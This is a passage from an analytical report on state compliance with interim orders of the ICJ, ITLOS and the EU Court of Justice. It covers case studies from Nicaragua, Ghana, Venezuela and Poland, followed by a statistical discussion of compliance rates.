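It is less clear whether Nicaragua intended the breach. Its lawyers called it "unintentional". Tomka and the three other judges who signed the declaration rejected that word, since a senior official had acted deliberately and in the name of the state. They were right about the law, but to predict behaviour we also need to know whether the president chose to defy the court or failed to control a subordinate. Ortega's quick instruction to Pastora suggests a failure of control, but the camp suggests defiance, because Nicaragua never claimed that anyone had set it up without permission.

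Nicaragua faced little penalty for the breach. *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (ICJ, 2015) held that declaring the breach was adequate satisfaction, and rejected Costa Rica's request for its legal costs by twelve votes to four. Each side usually bears its own costs, and although the court can order otherwise, it had never done so. Judge Tomka and colleagues thought it should have made an exception here. They argued that nearly a week of hearings was perhaps the largest expense the breach had caused Costa Rica, and that Nicaragua could have spared it that expense by admitting the breach in September. They added that Costa Rica could recover what it spent on repairing the damage itself but not what it spent on going back to court, so the ruling favoured states that act alone over states that return to the judges.

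The majority answered with a single sentence about "the overall circumstances of the case". They may have given Nicaragua credit for admitting the breach and withdrawing, but they did not say so, and the four judges' argument was much stronger.

Compensation for material damage was a separate matter, and the two governments could not agree on a figure. On 2 February 2018 the ICJ fixed it at 378,890.59 US dollars. Costa Rica had asked for 6.7 million, according to DW's *Nicaragua must pay Costa Rica for wetlands damage* (2018), so it got less than 6 per cent of its claim. The total has four parts:

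- 120,000 dollars for the loss of what the wetland had provided, such as protection against natural hazards
- 2,708.39 dollars towards restoring it
- 236,032.16 dollars for Costa Rica's expenses
- 20,150.04 dollars in interest on those expenses

None of the compensation was a fine for disobeying the orders. Nicaraguan workers had felled close to 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares, according to JURIST's *UN court* (2018), but part of that damage dated from 2010, before any order existed. The expenses are easier to divide into those before and after the first order. The ICJ's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) awarded 80,926 dollars for Costa Rica's response between October 2010 and April 2011, 21,647 for monitoring the area afterwards and carrying out the two orders, and 133,459 mainly for a dyke across one of the 2013 channels. About 155,000 dollars of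 the expenses therefore arose after the first order, and most of that went to repairing the effects of the breach.

Nicaragua paid the full sum on 8 March 2018, more than three weeks before the deadline, according to ESCR-Net. A state that breaks an interim order may still pay promptly when the final amount owed is small.

### Ghana's wells

Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had never agreed on their sea border, and Ghana had licensed oil companies to work close to the line it claimed. The most valuable project was TEN, a group of fields that the British company Tullow Oil was developing. The two governments took the border dispute to a special chamber of ITLOS in December 2014. In February 2015, when Côte d'Ivoire asked the chamber to order a complete halt to the oil work, Tullow had already drilled wells and was preparing to start production.

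On 25 April 2015, the chamber's five judges told Ghana to ensure that no new drilling took place in the disputed area, but let it continue work on wells already drilled. They reasoned that drilling changes the seabed permanently, and that money might not fully make up for this if the area turned out to be Ivorian. But stopping all work would have caused Ghana and its contractors considerable financial loss, and idle equipment could deteriorate and pollute the sea. Ghana also had to monitor all activity in the area closely and ensure that nobody used unpublished exploration data to Côte d'Ivoire's disadvantage.

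This made the order easier to obey. Ghana kept the use of everything it had already paid for, and Tullow produced its first oil from TEN in August 2016, during the ban. Ghana only had to delay the next set of wells, and the oil left in the rock was still there when the ban ended. A complete halt would have left the investment idle for twenty-nine months, with a production vessel and crews on hire, and the pressure to get around the order would have been far greater.

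Côte d'Ivoire argued until the end of the case that Ghana had broken the order, but in their judgment of 23 September 2017 the judges unanimously found that it had not. They also drew a border close to the one Ghana had claimed. Côte d'Ivoire had every reason to look for a violation, and the judges who examined its allegations had written the order. Their finding is therefore much better evidence of obedience than Ghana's own report of compliance would have been. However, it doesn't establish whether Ghana acted as it did because of the order.

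Tullow's development plan called for more wells, but Tullow stopped drilling new ones when the order came and started again after the judgment. That is the pattern one would expect if the order caused the pause. The evidence is less clear in the tuna case, because Japan did not go back to experimental fishing when it could. The main reason for doubt about Tullow is the price of oil, which fell from over 100 dollars a barrel in mid-2014 to under 30 in early 2016. Tullow might have postponed some wells even without the order.

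The interim order was Ghana's only legal reason to wait. In the same judgment, the judges held that a state does not violate its neighbour's rights by working in a disputed area before the border is settled, even if the area later goes to the neighbour, so long as both claims are made in good faith. Without the order, Ghana could have drilled any number of wells and owed nothing for them.

The formula protects an applicant only against harm that has not yet begun. A ban on only new AI training runs would have the same weakness.

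### Guyana, Venezuela and the Essequibo

An arbitral tribunal awarded the land west of the Essequibo river to British Guiana, now Guyana, in 1899. Venezuela accepted the border for more than sixty years, then repudiated it shortly before Guyana became independent in 1966. It argued that the British and Russian arbitrators had colluded, according to JURIST's *ICJ opens oral hearings as Guyana asks court to affirm century-old boundary* (2026). The region makes up over two-thirds of Guyana's land. Companies have found more than 11 billion barrels of oil and gas in the waters off Guyana, and Venezuela claims part of those waters too (Guyana Times, *Venezuela border controversy*).

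Guyana sued in 2018 and asked the ICJ to confirm the 1899 award. In late 2023 Venezuela called a referendum, partly on making the disputed region a Venezuelan state, and Guyana asked for an interim order against it. On 1 December the judges told Venezuela to refrain from any action that would modify the existing situation, in which Guyana administers and controls the territory, and told both governments not to aggravate the dispute. They did not forbid the vote. Venezuela held it two days later and announced an overwhelming yes.

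President Nicolás Maduro signed a law for the "defence" of the region in April 2024 and announced plans to elect a governor for it, as NewsBase reports. Guyana went back to the court, which on 1 May 2025 repeated its earlier measures and ordered Venezuela not to hold elections, or prepare to hold them, in the disputed territory. Venezuela rejected the order, and on 25 May it elected a governor and legislators for "Guayana Esequiba".

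No court has ruled on whether Venezuela broke the order by electing a governor for the territory. Guyana had asked the judges to prohibit elections held in the territory or in respect of it, but they prohibited only elections "in" it. Venezuela opened no polling stations on land that Guyana controls, and the roughly 21,000 voters lived in a special constituency on the Venezuelan side, so Venezuela can argue that it obeyed the text. It probably still broke the order, because the judges had this election in mind when they wrote it, and electing a governor for a territory that another state governs is almost certain to aggravate the dispute.

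Guyana still runs the Essequibo, which was the main thing the judges wanted to preserve, and the governor Venezuela elected for the territory in 2025 has never governed it. This is weak evidence that Venezuela obeyed the orders, though, because an invasion would have meant crossing roadless jungle and risking a clash with the United States, and Venezuela had not attempted one in the decades before the orders. The orders may have added to those deterrents, but it is very hard to tell how much.

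Venezuela has taken part in the case while denying that the court has any say in it. It filed its last written pleading in August 2025, less than three months after holding the election (Demerara Waves, 2025), and the court scheduled time for its lawyers at the final hearings in May 2026. In November 2026, President Delcy Rodríguez restated Venezuela's "total non-recognition" of the ICJ and of any decision it might make on the territory, as *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba* (De La Cruz, 2026) reported for Venezuelan state radio. The government called instead for direct negotiations. Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, had ruled out such talks a few days earlier and promised that Guyana would abide by the ruling, according to Jamaica Observer's *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo* (2026).

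Ignite News' *Guyana again rules out border talks with Venezuela, awaits ICJ ruling* (2026) reported on 21 November that Guyana was still waiting for the judgment. Caribbean Today's *Guyana Confident of Victory as ICJ Prepares Ruling in Venezuela Border Case* had reported that Guyana's prime minister expected it between that month and January 2027. The judgment may not deal with the elections. The case is about the validity of the award and the course of the border, and when the ICJ accepted jurisdiction in 2020 it declined to hear claims about events after February 1966. Under *LaGrand* the judges could still rule on whether the orders were broken if Guyana asked them to, but they could also settle the border completely without judging the conduct of 2023 to 2025.

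### Clarity, cost and monitoring

The wetland order was the clearest of the three. Nobody was to be in a defined area of 3 square kilometres, so a photograph of a dredger there was enough to show a violation. Nicaragua breached the order anyway, but it had very little to argue about afterwards apart from the beach at the edge of the map. The ban on "new drilling" off Ghana was nearly as clear, and the judges had explained in advance which work could continue. Venezuela received the vaguest order in 2023 and a more precise one in 2025, and it took advantage of what each left open. If the judges had forbidden elections for the territory as well as in it, Venezuela would probably have held the vote anyway, but the court could have found a breach much more easily.

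How much a government stood to lose by obeying explains two of the cases fairly well. Ghana could wait for its wells. Maduro denied the court's authority, and cancelling the election on its order three weeks before the vote would have meant publicly retreating on a claim that most Venezuelans support. The wetland case doesn't fit this explanation. Nicaragua had the least to lose, since it could keep dredging the river, but the court still found a breach. Even when the government in the capital has little to lose by obeying, an order may be broken if the official on the spot wants something different and expects nobody to notice.

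He had some reason to expect that, because the judges had removed most of the witnesses when they ordered both countries to keep their people out of the swamp. Costa Rica had to rely on police flights and satellite pictures, and the ICJ noted elsewhere in the 2015 judgment that such pictures show little through thick vegetation. Drilling at sea is much harder to hide because a rig stays in place for weeks. Tullow, as a listed company, also had to tell its shareholders what it was doing in the disputed area.

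Better monitoring would have exposed the channels sooner, and Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, ordered his official to leave eight days after the pictures reached Costa Rica. Monitoring would have made no difference in Venezuela, because the government publicly advertised the election.

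## Interim orders backed by daily fines: two cases against Poland

The Court of Justice of the European Union can fine a member state for every day it ignores an interim order, while the ICJ and ITLOS have no way to enforce theirs. When Nicaragua broke the ICJ's order in 2013, the judges did not even make it pay Costa Rica's legal costs. In 2017 the EU court threatened Poland with fines of at least 100,000 euros a day over logging in the Białowieża Forest, and the logging largely stopped within weeks. In 2021 it fined Poland 500,000 euros a day over the Turów coal mine, but Poland kept mining.

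### How the court fines a state

Article 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court of Justice of the European Union order any interim measures it considers necessary, but does not mention fines. Article 260 allows fines when a state has lost a case and then failed to carry out the judgment, and Poland argued that the court could fine it only by that route. In *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017), fifteen judges rejected this argument. They reasoned from the purpose of interim orders, much as the ICJ had in *LaGrand*, and held that a judge who makes such an order must be able to make it effective. They saw a daily payment as a way to encourage compliance, not a punishment. Poland's reading had some basis, since the governments that wrote Article 260 had considered fines and specified when a state would owe them, but Poland had no higher court to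 appeal to.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, collects the fines, which go to the EU budget rather than to the applicant. *Answer given by Mr Sinkevičius on behalf of the European Commission* (Sinkevičius, 2021) describes the steps. The Commission asks the government how it intends to comply, and if it gets no evidence that the activity has stopped, it sends a call for payment. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission adds interest and then deducts the whole debt from sums that the EU owes the state, which is called offsetting. Poland receives a great deal of EU money for farming and regional development (Euronews, 2025), so the Commission could collect without Poland's cooperation.

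### Logging in the Białowieża Forest

Białowieża is one of Europe's best-preserved natural forests, and rare beetles, owls and woodpeckers live in its dead and centuries-old trees. In March 2016 the environment minister, Jan Szyszko, approved a plan that raised the logging limit in one of the forest's three managed districts from 63,471 cubic metres to 188,000. He cited an outbreak of the spruce bark beetle. In February 2017 the state forestry office ordered the removal of dead and infested trees in all three districts. The Commission sued on 20 July, and a week later the court's vice-president ordered a halt without waiting for Poland's answer.

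The ruling Law and Justice party vowed to carry on logging, according to *EU demands Polish 'reassurance' over ancient forest* (2017). But Poland told the judges that it was obeying the order fully, because the order allowed work needed for public safety and all the felling since July had been of that kind. The Commission produced satellite images from its own research centre and compared photographs taken by Polish citizens with official maps of the protected habitats. The images showed work in places with no apparent safety need. The judges said they had grounds to doubt that Poland had obeyed the July order, without ruling on whether it had broken it, and they also doubted that Poland would obey the next one.

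Poland also argued that stopping the logging would let the beetle ruin the forest. It put the damage at 3.24 billion zlotys, about 757 million euros, and asked the court to make the Commission deposit that amount as security. The figure came from a rule in Polish law on compensation for land that ceases to be forest, a strange way to measure the cost of a pause. The judges refused, noting that the halt would probably last only a few months and that Poland had not explained what serious harm the beetle could do in that time.

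The court's order of 20 November 2017 confirmed the halt to logging and narrowed the exception. Poland could fell trees only near roads and other important infrastructure, and only if signs or a temporary closure would not be enough. It had to prove the need each time, for example with photographs taken before and after. It had 15 days to report to the Commission. If the Commission then showed that the logging had not stopped, and Poland could not justify it, the court would impose a fine of at least 100,000 euros a day. The fine would be counted from the day Poland received the order, so Poland would not have saved money by waiting for the Commission to act before it stopped logging.

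The court never imposed the fine. Poland suspended logging in December, according to DW's *Hope for Poland's primeval forest*. The new environment minister, Henryk Kowalczyk, said there was no evidence of logging after 20 November except for safety, according to Reuters' *Poland spares forest to win EU favour, but damage already done* (2018). Experts from UNESCO and the conservation union IUCN inspected the forest in 2018 and also accepted that the felling had ceased at the start of that year, according to WWF Poland's summary of their report, *Podsumowanie raportu UNESCO/IUCN ws Puszczy Białowieskiej* (2019). They had called the logging a serious threat to the site, so they had no reason to flatter the government. But WWF Poland's *Shadow report on the state of conservation* (2019) says that foresters went on removing dead trees after the ban and relabelled the work as public safety. Both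 accounts may be right, if the large-scale felling ended and some of the smaller work went beyond what the safety exception allowed.

By then Poland had done most of the logging it wanted. WWF Poland puts the 2017 harvest at 190,000 cubic metres, the most in 30 years. The Commission's July application counted just over 35,000 cubic metres since January. If the two figures measure the same thing, most of the year's felling came after the Commission had compiled its case, and much of it probably came after the first order. Reuters found in official forestry data that foresters had already reached the logging quotas to 2021 and, in one part of the forest, had also used more than half of the enlarged quota. They would have needed new permission to continue at that pace almost anywhere in the forest.

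The final judgment of April 2018 went against Poland and ended the interim order. Large-scale logging did not resume. In March 2021 the government approved a new plan that allowed some felling, but not in stands more than a century old or during the birds' breeding season (Euronews (2021)). In the Polish government's *Poland implements CJEU judgment*, ministers presented the plan as carrying out the ruling and said that the Commission had raised no objection.

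### Mining at Turów

The Turów mine, an open pit near the Czech and German borders, supplies lignite, a soft brown coal, to a 1.5-gigawatt power station. In March 2020 Poland extended the mining permit to 2026 without assessing the environmental impact. The Czech Republic complained that the pit was draining groundwater from its side of the border, and on 26 February 2021 it sued Poland at the EU Court of Justice. Member states very rarely sue each other there, and this was only the ninth such case.

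On 21 May 2021 the vice-president of the Court of Justice of the European Union, Rosario Silva de Lapuerta, ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów at once. The Court's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021) sets out her reasoning. She found that the drain on Czech drinking water was serious and could not be undone later, and that Poland had in effect admitted the problem by starting to build an underground barrier, which would not be ready until 2023. Poland replied that without coal the power station would shut down for good, but she found that it had offered no proof and that network operators could balance the loss of one plant. She treated job losses as financial harm that could be compensated afterwards.

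Poland refused to stop mining, saying that closing the mine would threaten the energy security of millions of Poles (Radio Prague International's *Poland fined over refusal to stop mining activity close to Czech border*). On 7 June the Czech Republic asked the court to fine Poland 5 million euros a day. On 20 September Silva de Lapuerta set the fine at 500,000 euros a day, according to a court statement that IEU Monitoring reproduced. Poland refused to pay, and the mine was still operating when the two governments settled on 3 February 2022. Poland agreed to pay the Czech Republic 45 million euros, build an underground water barrier and fund local environmental projects (Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines*, 2024). The barrier was a small concession because Poland had already promised to build one.

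The fine of 500,000 euros a day ran for 137 days, from 20 September to 3 February, for the total of 68.5 million euros that the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty* (2024) reports. Poland owed nothing for the 122 days between the order and the fine, so the average over the whole period of disobedience was about 264,000 euros a day.

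The Commission recovered the money through five decisions, dated 7 and 8 February, 16 and 31 March and 16 May 2022, all after the settlement. Poland therefore lost no money while it was defying the order, although it knew from the autumn that the deductions were coming.

### Whether the settlement cancelled the fines

Poland sued to get the money back, arguing that the Czechs had retroactively cancelled the fines by withdrawing their case. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected this in May 2024. On appeal, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, whose job was to propose a solution to the judges, sided with Poland. She argued that interim relief only protects the coming judgment, and that the parties control whether there will be one (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Kokott*, 2025). In her view, if they settle, there is nothing left to protect, and keeping the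 fine in place would be a punishment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Poland's appeal on 22 January 2026 (*The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026). The Court held that a judge may lift a daily penalty for the future but may not cancel what a state already owes, and that the parties cannot cancel that debt by agreement either. The penalty exists to make EU law effective in the general interest, not only to help the applicant.

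The judges' rule that the debt survives a settlement seems better than Kokott's view for encouraging obedience to interim orders. If settling wiped out the debt, a government could ignore an order for months, strike a deal just before judgment, and pay nothing for the delay. Kokott's view does have some merit, because it would have given Poland a stronger reason to settle early in the autumn and let the Czechs ask for more in return. Poland learned that it still owed the money nearly four years after the dispute had ended, so uncertainty about the rule may have weakened the fine while it was running.

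### Why the logging stopped and the mining did not

How much Poland had to give up to obey probably explains most of the difference. By December 2017 it could stop felling and lose very little. A senior EU official told Reuters that the forest "costs them nothing" (The Daily Herald, *Poland spares forest to win EU's favour, but damage already done*). Poland had more to lose at Turów. The complex is a major local employer and generates at least 5 per cent of the country's electricity, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rejects Poland's appeal against €68.5m fine over coal mine* (2026), which reported that it was still running this year.

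The larger fine was five times the forest fine but much weaker relative to the activity it was meant to stop. A 1.5-gigawatt plant at full output produces 36,000 megawatt-hours a day, so 500,000 euros a day works out at roughly 14 euros per megawatt-hour, or 21 if the plant ran at two-thirds of full output. Electricity sold for several times that in Europe that winter. The 5 million euros a day that the Czechs had asked for would have come to about 139 euros per megawatt-hour at full output, and might well have made the plant run at a loss.

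Domestic politics also favoured ending the logging. Szyszko, who had approved it and defended it in person in Luxembourg, lost his post in a reshuffle in January 2018, and his successor could end it without contradicting himself. The environmental law group ClientEarth says Szyszko lost the post because of the forest case (*Final judgment of the EU Court of Justice*), but the group had brought the original complaint, and several other ministers went at the same time. A government source told Reuters that Warsaw was ready to give way on Białowieża and expected Brussels to ease off on Poland's reform of the courts in return. If that is true, Poland stopped partly to win that concession, and the threatened fine was only one of its reasons.

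In the Turów case Poland could also end the fines without closing the mine. Talks with Prague had begun in June 2021 (The Peninsula), and the Czechs ultimately wanted clean water and compensation. The fine very likely helped the Czechs. Each day of delay cost Poland half a million euros, so the 45 million it paid Prague equalled 90 days of fines, and the agreement came within five months of the penalty after a summer of fruitless talks. There were other reasons to settle that week. A new Czech government had taken office in December, and on 3 February, the day of the settlement, another advocate general advised the judges that Poland had broken EU law. Still, the fine seems to have produced a deal even though it failed to enforce the order, and the water kept draining in the meantime.

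The Commission could hardly have settled the forest case for money, because it was suing to uphold the law on habitats. It also had satellite analysts, control of EU funds that Poland wanted, and several other disputes with Poland in which it could offer or withhold concessions. The Czech Republic had none of these, and it lost no money by agreeing to end the fines, since they went to the EU budget.

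A court imposes a fine only when the threat of one has failed, so fines always fall on the more stubborn cases. The two cases therefore don't show that threats work better than fines. Poland had known since 2017 that the court could fine it, and since 7 June 2021 that the Czech Republic was asking for a fine, so the threat failed at Turów too.

### One state and one ruling party

Two cases cannot separate these explanations, because they differed in what Poland stood to lose by obeying, the applicant, the politics and how Poland could end the dispute. Comparing Poland's conduct before and after a fine was threatened or imposed within each case is a little cleaner. In 2017 Poland ignored an order without a penalty for 116 days, then stopped logging within weeks of the threat, but the logging quotas had run out and the government was changing in those same weeks. At Turów it kept mining through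 122 days without a fine and 137 days with one.

The same party governed Poland in both years, and it was in open conflict with Brussels over judges. That conflict led to a third fine, outside the environmental field. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay 1 million euros a day for ignoring an interim order on its judiciary. The court halved the sum after Poland made some concessions, and Poland never paid voluntarily, according to European Newsroom. The Commission deducted about 320 million euros. So the largest of the three fines led to partial obedience. The Polish cases don't show whether Germany or Portugal would have held out as long at Turów.

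The two cases also provide little evidence about states outside the EU. The Commission could collect the fines because it was already sending Poland money and could deduct them. The ICJ and ITLOS have no such payments to deduct from, so a government could refuse to pay a daily fine from either court, just as it could refuse to obey the original order.

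## Counting compliance: the datasets and their limits

According to the most widely repeated figure, states have obeyed about half of the ICJ's interim orders since 2001. A survey of decisions under UNCLOS found that states had carried out the great majority. Both figures may be right, because they cover different courts, different kinds of decision and very different disputes. Neither is much use unless the reader knows what the researcher counted and what qualified as obedience.

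### Judgments and interim orders at the ICJ

Constanze Schulte's *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) covers the ICJ's judgments and interim orders from the Corfu Channel case of the late 1940s to a judgment of 2002, and traces what governments did after each decision that required something of them. The record on judgments was good. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) reports that Schulte found open and wilful disregard only of the judgments in the Corfu Channel, Icelandic fisheries, Tehran hostages and Nicaragua cases. Schulte called the record on interim orders "far from satisfactory".

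Part of that gap comes from timing, because a state can obey a judgment decades late and still get some credit. Albania and Britain settled the Corfu Channel case in 1992 and carried out the settlement in 1996, 47 years after the judgment. Llamzon's *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007) treats this as a prime example of eventual compliance. An interim order lapses when the case ends, so a state that waits that long has disobeyed it.

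Another part probably reflects the legal doubt that lasted until *LaGrand*, and Llamzon studied only final judgments partly for that reason.

Even for judgments, the compliance count depends on who does it. Schulte found insufficient evidence that any state had disobeyed a judgment given after the Nicaragua case of 1986. Colter Paulson looked at nearly the same judgments and found weaker compliance in five. Paulson estimated that states had fully complied with 80 per cent of decisions between 1946 and 1987, and with 60 per cent from then until 2004. Llamzon uses Paulson's definition, under which a state complies if it accepts the judgment as final and performs it reasonably and in good faith. Llamzon admits these criteria are subjective and suggests that this explains some of the disagreement.

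In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb graded compliance with the judgments of a more recent decade as full in five cases, partial in four and absent in four. Another five judgments required nothing of anyone. The same 13 grades give a compliance rate of 38 per cent if only full compliance counts, and 69 per cent if partial compliance counts too.

### Where the figure of one half comes from

Garay and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate by the lawyer Matei Alexianu, who put compliance with the ICJ's interim orders at around 50 per cent and said it was falling as the court took on more controversial cases. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* also gives a declining rate of about 50 per cent since *LaGrand*. In March 2026 Sabeeh Khayyat wrote in Völkerrechtsblog that non-compliance in substance "hovers at around 50% of cases since 2001". Alexianu had used almost the same words, so these are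 probably not three independent counts.

Vosloo (2024) took the more useful step of publishing the data, in *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ*. The dataset accompanies a Leiden University master's thesis on the effect of *LaGrand* and covers orders from 22 May 1947, when the Corfu Channel case began, to the end of 2023. It is free to download and reuse, so sceptics can argue about individual orders, which a percentage alone would not allow. It stops just before the first Gaza orders in January 2024, so any compliance rate calculated from it omits some of the court's most bitterly disputed orders.

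Khayyat also finds that states have filed every compliance report the ICJ has requested, but this figure depends on which states the court asks. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine but did not require regular reports, as it had in the Rohingya case two years earlier. Gapsa (2022) found this surprising and suggested that the judges may have expected Russia to disobey. If the court does not ask the governments least likely to report, the reporting rate will stay at 100 per cent regardless of their attitude to the court. ITLOS automatically requires every party to report, and Russia filed nothing in the Arctic Sunrise case.

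### How LaGrand changed the orders being counted

A change in the compliance rate after *LaGrand* in 2001 would not by itself show that governments had become more or less obedient. The judgment removed the excuse that interim orders were only advice, but it also seems to have changed what applicants ask for and what the judges grant, and those changes can also move the rate.

Saengkrai and Yüksel broke each request into items, 252 in all, and recorded what the judges did with each one. One author coded each item under written rules and another checked it. The rules and the data are public. Applicants asked for interim measures in 33 of the 100 cases before 2001 and in 27 of the 64 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The average number of items in the cases with requests rose from 2.8 to 5.9.

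The judges granted at least one measure in 13 of the 33 earlier cases and in 18 of the 27 later ones, so they did not become less willing to make some kind of order. But they changed how much of each request they granted, and the change depended on the type of dispute. Where there was neither armed conflict nor an imminent threat to life, Saengkrai and Yüksel's statistical model shows that a full grant was about 15 percentage points less likely after 2001 and a refusal about 30 points more likely. In armed conflicts, full grants held steady and partial grants rose by about 15 points.

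The ICJ's interim orders increasingly come from wars, where one would expect states to obey least. Garay and colleagues note that the court issued eight orders in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in its first fifty years, and that states have largely ignored those about the Rohingya, Ukraine and Gaza. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* attributes 15 of 26 recent measures to the Security Council's paralysis or lack of interest.

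An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that states obey 70 per cent of orders in ordinary disputes and 30 per cent in wars. If half of the orders concern wars, the overall compliance rate is 50 per cent. If three-quarters do, it falls to 40 per cent, although no government has changed its behaviour.

Other changes may push the rate up. When the judges grant only part of a request, they now often narrow what the measure covers (19 times since 2001, compared with 4 before) or impose the duty on both sides (20 times, compared with 8). A narrower order is easier to obey, and a shared duty makes it harder to blame one state for a failure, as happened over the Johor Strait. The judges also added an instruction not to aggravate the dispute, without being asked, nine times before 2001 but only once afterwards. Compliance with that instruction is very hard to judge, so recent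 orders should be somewhat easier to code than old ones.

Saengkrai and Yüksel say their evidence shows correlation, not cause. States now hire specialist law firms that routinely request interim measures, and some of the extra requests may just be weaker. Resource disputes offer too few cases for the comparison anyway. Before *LaGrand*, the ICJ issued orders in this field to Iran, Iceland and France, and all three refused to obey. Since then it has issued orders to Nicaragua, which broke the first and apparently obeyed the second, and to Venezuela. One partial success and one failure do not show that *LaGrand* changed how governments behave.

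### Why the record under UNCLOS looks better

Phan (2019) examined what states did after decisions by courts and tribunals under UNCLOS and concluded that they had implemented an "overwhelming majority" of those decisions. Phan includes permanent members of the Security Council among the states that complied, though other evidence complicates this.

The finding covers decisions of every kind, including final judgments, arbitral awards and prompt-release rulings as well as interim orders. Under the prompt-release procedure, a state that has seized a foreign ship, typically for illegal fishing, must let it go once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If it refuses, the ship's home state can go to ITLOS, which mostly decides how large the bond should be. The coastal state gives up very little by obeying, because it holds the bond and can continue its prosecution. A count that includes these rulings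 will therefore show higher compliance than a count of interim orders alone.

The two courts also hear different disputes. UNCLOS covers the sea, and Article 298 lets members exclude disputes about military activities from its courts, but the ICJ has no equivalent rule. Because Russia has accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention, the court could order it to halt its invasion of Ukraine. ITLOS has only ordered Russia to release four vessels and the people detained with them.

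ITLOS also tends to order milder measures, such as the duties to cooperate it imposed on Britain and Singapore. None of its orders in resource disputes has required as much of a government as the ICJ's orders to Iceland and France did.

### Fourteen resource disputes, graded

In the table below, each dispute has one row even if the court made several orders, because a state's second response is not independent of its first. Thirteen disputes appear in the case histories above. The fourteenth is the British–Iranian oil dispute, in which Iran disregarded the order of 1951. The table omits Ratle because India's limits run into 2027, and *LaGrand* and the Ukrainian naval vessels because they were not about resources or the environment. The columns follow the four questions about obedience, and a dash means there was no matching conduct to explain.

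| Respondent and first order | Court | Did conduct match? | On time? | Did the order cause it? | Did the state accept it was bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, oil, 1951 | ICJ | No | No | – | No |
| Iceland, cod, 1972 | ICJ | No | No | – | No |
| France, fallout, 1973 | ICJ | No | No | – | No |
| Japan, tuna, 1999 | ITLOS | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Britain, MOX plant, 2001 | ITLOS | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
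| Singapore, land reclamation, 2003 | ITLOS | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Nicaragua, wetland, 2011 | ICJ | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| India, Kishenganga, 2011 | Indus arbitrators | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Russia, Arctic Sunrise, 2013 | ITLOS | Partly | No | Unclear | No |
| Ghana, oil wells, 2015 | ITLOS | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Poland, Białowieża, 2017 | EU court | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
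| Nigeria, San Padre Pio, 2019 | ITLOS | Partly | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Poland, Turów, 2021 | EU court | No | No | – | Partly |
| Venezuela, Essequibo, 2023 | ICJ | Probably not | No | – | No |

A strict rule counts a state as compliant only if the first two answers are both "yes". Japan, India and Ghana pass, or 3 out of 14 (21 per cent). A lenient rule accepts a partial match at any date, provided the state had not already finished what the order forbade. Six more states pass, for a total of 9 out of 14 (64 per cent). The same fourteen histories can therefore support the claim that states usually obey these orders or that they rarely do, depending on the rule.

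None of the three states that pass the strict test had to give up much. No state in the table promptly and completely stopped an activity that its government regarded as vital.

The column on causes is the least encouraging. The order was probably the main reason for the state's conduct in only two disputes, India's and Ghana's, and the price of oil leaves some doubt about Ghana. In the last column, all seven states that accepted that they were bound complied at least in part, while only one of the five that flatly denied it did so. But a state may deny that it is bound because it already intends to disobey, just as it may refuse to appear for that reason, so these figures don't show that acceptance leads to compliance.

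### How little fourteen cases can settle

If these disputes were a random sample from a much larger set, a 95 per cent confidence interval would be a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in 95 out of 100 such samples. The simplest textbook formula works badly with so few cases. For 3 out of 14, it gives an impossible lower limit just below zero, so statisticians prefer a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

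Write *p* for the share of states that complied, *n* for the number of cases and *z* for 1.96, the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. Under the lenient rule the steps are:

1. The share is *p* = 9 ÷ 14 = 0.643. With *z*² = 3.84, *z*² ÷ *n* = 0.274.
2. The centre of the range is (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) = (0.643 + 0.137) ÷ 1.274 = 0.612.
3. The margin is *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.0164 + 0.0049) ÷ 1.274 = 0.224.
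4. The range runs from 0.612 − 0.224 to 0.612 + 0.224, or from 39 to 84 per cent.

The same steps for the strict rule give 8 to 48 per cent. Together, the ranges for the two rules include almost every compliance rate except zero and 100 per cent.

The ICJ's figure of one half is not much more certain. Saengkrai and Yüksel's data contain 18 cases after 2001 in which the court granted a measure. If states obeyed in nine of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the compliance rate is 29 to 71 per cent. Estimating a rate near one half to within ten percentage points either way would take about 96 independent cases, and the ICJ had granted interim measures in 31 cases up to 2024.

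The real uncertainty is wider than these ranges because the cases are not a random sample. Poland appears twice under the same ruling party, and well-documented disputes are more likely to be included in any such table.

Under the lenient rule, all six ITLOS disputes count as compliance, but only one of the five ICJ disputes does. If the choice of court made no difference, chance would produce so lopsided a split about once in 66 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the split does not mean that ITLOS has more authority. Its orders were less demanding, and three of the five ICJ orders date from the years when the legal force of such orders was in doubt.

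### Judgment calls and vague orders

A coder could reasonably reverse several grades in the table. Japan fails the strict test on New Zealand's reading of the tuna order. Britain and Singapore fail it only because they were slow, and their neighbours were partly responsible for that. If a coder excused both delays, the strict compliance rate would rise from 21 to 36 per cent.

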